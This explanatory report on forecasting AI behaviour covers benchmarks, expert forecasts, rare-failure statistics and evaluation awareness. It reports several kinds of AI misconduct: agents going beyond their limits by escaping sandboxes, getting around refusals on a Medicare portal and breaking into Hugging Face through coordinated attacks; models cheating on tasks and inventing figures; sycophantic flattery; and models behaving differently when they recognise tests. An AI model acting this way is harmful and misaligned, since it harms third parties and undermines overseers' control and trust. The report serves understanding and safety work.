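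A high score on Epoch AI's index did not reliably signal that the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores was near. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, came within 1.5 points of the index's record. But it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The result also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this second harness. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7%, compared with 35.2% on the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with Sol in *How enabling two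 settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A forecaster who knew everything about a model's training would therefore still have to guess what software people would build around it.

The benchmark's designers were also surprised. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that solved the games to need more moves than people, but with the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

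### How expert forecasts have fared

Forecasters can also ask people to weigh all this evidence and give a probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 participants for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

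| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 1.91, close to the worst possible score of 2. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of a mistake, though not four times as strong, because a single underestimate of AI progress could have caused them all.

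The experts came closest on QuALITY, where they gave the actual outcome almost an even chance. The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Over all 38 questions, both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. The median of their forecasts was also considerably better than a typical individual's. But individuals did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue, and even the median did not beat the second rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which made it hard to do better than extending the trend.

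The Forecasting Research Institute has set up a panel that regularly answers new questions. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

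A comment below the post points out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of five is consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. The median expert's forecast was too low, but it is unclear by how much. Some participants forecast far more than the median, including the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters, who forecast at least 60% by 2030.

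Forecasts about the more distant future have no record of this kind. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how it would affect society in the long term. Accuracy on short-term questions may be a poor guide to whose answers to trust, because in the 2022 tournament it had almost no correlation with what people believed about the risk of human extinction or other existential catastrophes by 2100.

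## From tests to deployment: what can be inferred about a trained model

Once a model exists, its developers can run it and count what it does, so they depend much less on the record of earlier models. Counting works well for common behaviour. In the kitchen shop, 20 forbidden promises in 1,000 conversations were enough to estimate a rate of about 2%. But a test will probably miss very rare faults, and a widely used model has so many conversations that these faults will still occur.

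### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a fault occurs on average once in a million conversations. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the model then has 100 million conversations with the public, the fault should occur about 100 times. For this reason, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that behaviour nobody observed during development will become prominent after release.

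A test without failures does give an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean falls below 5% once *np* exceeds about 3. After *n* clean tests, the developer can therefore rule out failure rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Ten thousand clean tests still allow a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests, and a person or a program has to check every one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities as low as one in a billion, where simple sampling is infeasible.

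Developers still report evaluations with no observed failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true misgrading rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. They add that if two models both show no failures, we cannot tell from those results which is safer. They ran a small model 2,000 times before and after training it to write more secure code, and typically saw no failures in either version. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the training had helped.

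### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A single reply shows whether a query caused a failure, but not how close it came. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden information to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test. They call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, and their method has five steps:

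1. Collect up to 1,000 test queries and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each. Sampling every query many times is expensive, so for most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the queries scored at least that high. With 1,000 queries, the shares run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.
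4. Fit a straight line to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

If ψₙ is the score that only one query in *n* reaches, the line is

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

where *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. In the Gumbel type, the share of cases above a high value shrinks by a constant factor with each further unit, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of this type, supporting the assumption by analogy with scaling laws and then testing it by experiment.

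Suppose the shop's supplier tests 1,000 messages from customers who want a refund that the policy forbids. The first two rows of this table come from the test, and the others extend the line:

| Message | Chance of getting a forbidden promise |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 32% |

−ln *p* halves from each row to the next, from 9.2 to 4.6, 2.3 and 1.15. If all the messages follow this pattern and the supplier samples one reply to each, the test has only about a 2% chance of revealing any forbidden promise. But among 100,000 messages of the same kind, the supplier should expect five or six to draw out such a promise on the first reply.

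Jones and colleagues needed far more queries to check such forecasts than to make them. They had a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then tested models from Anthropic's Claude family, using small random subsets of the queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

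Over a wider range of settings, the share was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

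The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of what people worry about, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but did not study changes in their content. An attacker who reads about a successful trick will send more like it, and customers may use the agent in ways the tests did not cover. The experiments also covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, whereas popular models answer billions a day.

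Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rate of a rare failure by deliberately making it more common. They compare a model before and after safety training and calculate how the training changed the probability of each token. Then they reverse that change, going past the point where safety training began, until failures are frequent enough to count. From those failures they estimate the failure rate and how steeply it is changing, then extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting. For versions of one small open model, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled replies.

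The supplier could use this method, but the shop's owner could not, because it needs both versions of the model and their full token probabilities. It also applies only to failures that somebody has already defined.

### Predicting success task by task

An owner can know a model's failure rate accurately without knowing which conversations will go wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance of 62.5%. One does badly mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger can check the map or the weather before deciding whether to take the car. Two others fail in no obvious pattern. The paper argues that, other things being equal, the more predictable systems are better. It recommends forecasting whether a system's output will be acceptable, rather than the output itself. A program that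 makes such forecasts for individual tasks is called an assessor.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied several families of models and found that they did better on questions that people find easier. But the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions that they answered reliably, so the simplest assessor, which would predict success on easy tasks and failure on hard ones, would sometimes be wrong even about easy tasks. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the finding does not show how often current ones fail on easy questions.

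A single scale of difficulty may be too crude. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of various subjects and understanding what other people believe. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each a question requires, from 0 to 5 or more. They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and gave them to 15 models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

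Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' simplest illustration has a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. They predict that the model will fail, because the second demand is greater than the second ability. A forecaster who compared only the averages would have predicted success, because the model's average ability is well above the average demand. For their actual forecasts, the researchers train an assessor on the ratings.

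Two of the 18 scales measure features of a question that can distort a score without reflecting the model's ability. One measures how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. The other measures how much work the question contains. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

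According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, the method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed, since always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be 80% accurate. A better sign is that the method outperformed assessors that work directly from the question text, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

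A model's success depends on its tendencies as well as its ability. It may withhold an answer it knows, or guess confidently when it doesn't know. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes adding tendencies to the forecast. The study prompted ten models to be unusually hesitant or unusually willing to answer, and compared assessors that were given information about these tendencies with assessors that were given only the demands of each question.

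It would take less work to ask the model whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. The shop's agent might similarly estimate a 95% chance of success on easy refund requests and 85% on hard ones, when its real success rates are 80% and 50%. The owner could still use these estimates to decide which conversations to pass to staff. She should be more wary of the agent's rating of its skill at refunds in general, since *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found such ratings comparatively unreliable.

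### Narrow training with broad effects

Each of these forecasts is about a particular version of a model. Companies often fine-tune a model for a job, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and this can change behaviour unrelated to the job.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security hole that the user did not ask for and is not told about. The resulting models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostility to people in conversations unrelated to programming. On a selected set of non-programming questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

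*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparisons that helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The second group had also learned to write insecure code, so that alone cannot explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on the code harming the person who asked for help.

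Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings show that the effect was unforeseen, and are better evidence of this than recollections after the event. They do not show that it was unforeseeable, because anyone with access to fine-tuning could have discovered it by running the same experiment.

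Later work has tried to explain why the effects of this training spread so far. *Follow the Gradient* describes a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who compared models that had become misaligned through different kinds of fine-tuning. A general trait can correspond to a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers, and the different kinds of training all pushed the models in a similar direction. Wang and colleagues argue that general misalignment fits the examples with lower loss than a special habit of writing insecure code, is more stable, and has more influence on the text that models see in pre-training. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a tendency the model already had.

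*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a different mechanism: training on insecure code erodes the effects of earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible but lead to different predictions. If safety training normally prevents the behaviour, insecure code should have less effect on a model that never had safety training. If misalignment has a common direction, developers could measure how far a new set of training examples moves a model along it, and might get a warning before any test produced a harmful answer.

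No one can yet use either explanation to calculate the 20% figure in advance, but both give developers a reason to test widely after narrow training. If the shop's supplier fine-tuned the agent on conversations in which staff tricked customers out of refunds they were owed, it would be unwise to test only how the agent handled refunds.

### When conditions change

An unchanged model's behaviour can drift from its test results because its users and their tasks change. Developers can reduce this problem by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at OpenAI. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour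 in the replies. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from four releases.

They compared their forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, and the existing tests 54%. (This covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the existing tests did not measure the other kinds. Over all kinds, the replays were right 84% of the time.)

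The replays did less well against a much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. Human forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly found it hard to do better than extending the trend. Replays helped mainly when the rate of misbehaviour changed. They were more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

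Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the data they would use to check them. But they had updated the forecasting software after GPT-5.4 came out, so the test did not perfectly imitate a forecast made before release.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had looked something up. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the software used for the replays and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

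The conversations also changed over time. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one month may be a poor forecast for another. Older conversations from a different source gave worse but still useful forecasts. When Williams and colleagues replayed a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

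Replaying old conversations can miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Replaying also cannot show how people will use an ability that older models lacked. If the shop's new agent can telephone the courier, no recorded conversation will include a customer asking it to call.

Companies can keep measuring after release, but they tend to count things like clicks and completed tasks. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that these counts show whether the system serves the company that runs it, not whether it helps users check what it tells them.

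### When a model recognises a test

Tests can also mislead when the model recognises them as tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may then behave differently, like a driver who slows down only for speed cameras. This does not require anything like a driver's motives, only that training has linked the signs of a test to different behaviour.

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use, asking nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated this with newer models and transcripts in *EvalDetectBench*. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three commercial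 developers in the study, the newest model scored highest.

These numbers depend on which questions researchers ask. The questions that worked best for one model could be nearly useless for another, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose a separate set for each. They also found that every judging model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. A comparison that drew its real conversations from different models could therefore rank the judges incorrectly.

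Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation. When GPT-5.2 read its own transcripts, it classified 98.9% to 100% of those from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from students who wanted help with schoolwork and from people trying out the model's abilities.

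A model may be able to recognise tests without behaving differently in them. Its chain of thought can provide evidence of this recognition. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. Williams and colleagues found reasoning about how the model was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. These figures are minimums for awareness, because a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has.

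*EvalDetectBench* cites more direct evidence from several experiments in which researchers strengthened or removed a model's internal signal for "this is a test", and the model's behaviour on safety tests shifted. OpenAI also states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. A model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because the harm in a simulation isn't real.

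Running more tests does not correct this bias. The shop's agent might, for example, recognise 99% of tests, mistake 5% of real conversations for tests, and follow the refund policy perfectly whenever it classifies a conversation as a test. If it makes a forbidden promise in 2% of all other conversations, 10,000 tests would reveal about 2 forbidden promises, while 10,000 real conversations would contain about 190. A million tests would give the supplier a more precise estimate of the 0.02% rate in tests, but not of the 1.9% rate in real conversations.

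Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests, since they begin with the words of real users. The rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use on all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of evaluation awareness. Agents are more difficult to test this way. If an agent could really send emails and delete files during a replay, it might cause the harm the replay was meant to predict, so a second model has to simulate the responses of the agent's tools.

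Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They had GPT-5.4 pick the real session from a pair, one real and one simulated. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had a copy of the code, the original session, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as random guessing. A more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

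## What deployed systems did that nobody expected

A test protects people only if it covers the behaviour that matters and the developer acts on the result. Developers had tested the systems in all five cases below. In four, a system still did something they did not expect. In the fifth, the developer held the model back after a warning from the tests.

| System | Status at the time | What it did | Who noticed, and how soon |
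|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Public preview | Threatened users and declared its love to one | Users, within days |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Public use | Flattered users and praised bad ideas | Users, within days |
| An OpenAI agent, June 2026 | Under test | Opened non-public files on an Australian government portal | OpenAI, up to eight weeks later |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Under test | Broke into the company Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
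| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Under test | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI, before release |

People often could not have foreseen exactly what a system would do, such as threaten a particular user, but they could usually have foreseen the kind of behaviour, because someone had already described the danger or a practical test would have exposed it.

### Bing's long conversations

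Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. The chatbot said its name was Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for it. It also told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

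Microsoft had built the chatbot to help people search, and admitted that it had not fully imagined them talking to it for entertainment. The company found that the chatbot's tone could go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions. Because each reply affects the next, a long conversation can produce behaviour that never appears in short tests.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is fair about the exact act, since no tester would have thought to test for a declaration of love to a married columnist, but the kind of act was foreseeable. Testers could easily have held conversations of 15 questions, and in November 2022 someone had complained on Microsoft's own support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, which the company was then trying out.

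On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation with its chatbot to five questions. The limit worked without anyone having to predict what the chatbot would say in longer conversations.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged users' anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

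*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release an update that made a model sycophantic, meaning prone to telling people what they want to hear. The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI thought that one cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

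This was the most foreseeable of the four surprises. Researchers at Anthropic had measured sycophancy in language models in 2022, and in 2023 they published evidence that training on people's preferences encourages it. A developer can also test for it easily by showing the model a bad business plan, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the replies. Such a test would probably have caught this update before release, so even the exact fault was close to foreseeable.

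The user trial could not have caught it, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal model questions about Australia to research online, including one about public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused its requests, the agent got around the refusals, read public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

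Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The damage was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said, when he announced the breach, that there was no sign so far of access to personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

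Finding the breach took much longer than carrying it out. The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time, and the government's own systems did not detect it. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching through billions of past training and test runs. It told the responsible agency, Services Australia, 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address the agency kept for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Albanese told the public on 24 September, two weeks after the email and 97 days after the breach.

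Nobody could have predicted that an agent would target this particular portal, but OpenAI had discovered a similar act more than three weeks before the Medicare breach. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company found on 25 May that a model looking up earnings in a California county had found someone's access key online and used it without permission. When that also failed, the model invented the figures. In both cases, an agent was trying to answer an ordinary question and, when the normal method failed, used one that nobody had authorised.

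Albanese similarly said that AI companies had identified this risk themselves, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*. The evaluation tested whether the model could find answers about Australia, and a score for correct answers would not show whether the model accepted a refusal.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

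Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet.

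Some agents got out through weaknesses in a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

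The agents' chains of thought suggest why they attacked Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were probably impossible, and they soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. But they had also read that the scoring program might check how they got an answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to look for clues about the scoring program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how they got their answers, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

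The investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and did not study the earlier incidents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they wrote that, except where they noted it, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The earlier history therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own report:

- **8 May:** An agent in training could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and tried to break out of its sandbox to get them.
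- **12 and 13 May:** Agents began leaving one another notes in the shared software service. One used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file.
- **Late May:** Agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw an agent doing this and using the message board.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in the same security test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
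- **5 July:** After the shared service crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

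Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It knew an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a separate alarm led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found they held credentials stolen from Hugging Face. That was nine days after the break-in began and more than ten weeks after the first attempted escape.

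People have known for years that AI systems cheat on tests. OpenAI's own example, from about a decade ago, is a program that was supposed to finish a boat race but kept circling to collect the same rewards. At the beginning of May, though, few people would have expected hundreds of isolated agents to find one another and divide up the work of an attack. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of its kind. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had come as a surprise, and called it "an absolutely wild incident".

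By the end of June, OpenAI already had a real example of this kind of act. Agents in the same test had broken into a shared service and were working together, and one monitoring tool had detected this activity. The target was not entirely new either, since agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials twice in May. But nobody could have foreseen the exact route into Hugging Face, because it relied on weaknesses that had not yet been discovered.

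OpenAI's report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But none of these was new in July, and impossible tasks were probably common. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

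Training may also have made the attack more likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found cases in which a model earned a reward after breaking the rules. Such rewards strengthen the behaviour. Axios added that Anthropic and Meta had since said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### A warning before release

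In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. After the incidents of June and July, OpenAI knew what kind of act to look for, and this time it found the problem before release.

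We can't tell how much harm this prevented, because nobody will learn what the model would have done in public use while it stays unreleased. Its behaviour in tests is only a rough guide, since a model can behave very differently in different settings. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In some early experiments, the tested model did this over 100 times less often when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

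Even after a reduction of that size, a widely used model could still overstep its authority many times a day.

### What collections of incidents can show

These five cases are not a representative sample. Four became well known because something went wrong, and the fifth because a newspaper found out about it. Researchers collect incidents systematically to get a broader picture. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, listed 1,361 in 2026.

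Nobody can turn such a total into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times people used AI systems without incident. Suppose the shop's agent makes 20 forbidden promises in 1,000 conversations one month and 40 in 4,000 the next. Its failure rate fell from 2% to 1%, but a list of incidents would show only that failures had doubled.

The number of listed incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search its old records. Part of the rise in reported incidents in the autumn of 2026 therefore reflects this search, and some of the incidents were months old. OpenAI discovered the California case in May but published it in September, so a graph based on publication dates would show it months too late.

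Companies also choose what to report. In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six incidents and a policy for future disclosures. It said it would prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This is a sensible way to help other developers learn, but it favours surprises, so repeated cases of a familiar fault may go unreported. OpenAI warned that the six reports were not evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

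Some incidents reach the public only because outsiders find them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after Reuters reported the story. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already disclosed. A few days later, researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026).

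A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, so comparing companies by their number of incidents partly punishes openness. Outsiders can't fully correct for this, because they often can't tell whose agent they have found. Transluce, an independent research lab, found suspicious activity on several American government systems but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*.

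Any count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. Outlook India describes three cases involving federal agencies that headlines tended to group together. OpenAI's agents read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and used developer credentials they had found online to get public data from the Census Bureau. An agent that appeared to be OpenAI's tried to hack a Department of Education website and failed. One list might include all three cases and another only the attempted hack.

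*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents broadly, including events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Under that definition, the alarm of 27 June might have counted as an incident two weeks before the attack. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. The European Union's code for AI developers sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki do not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

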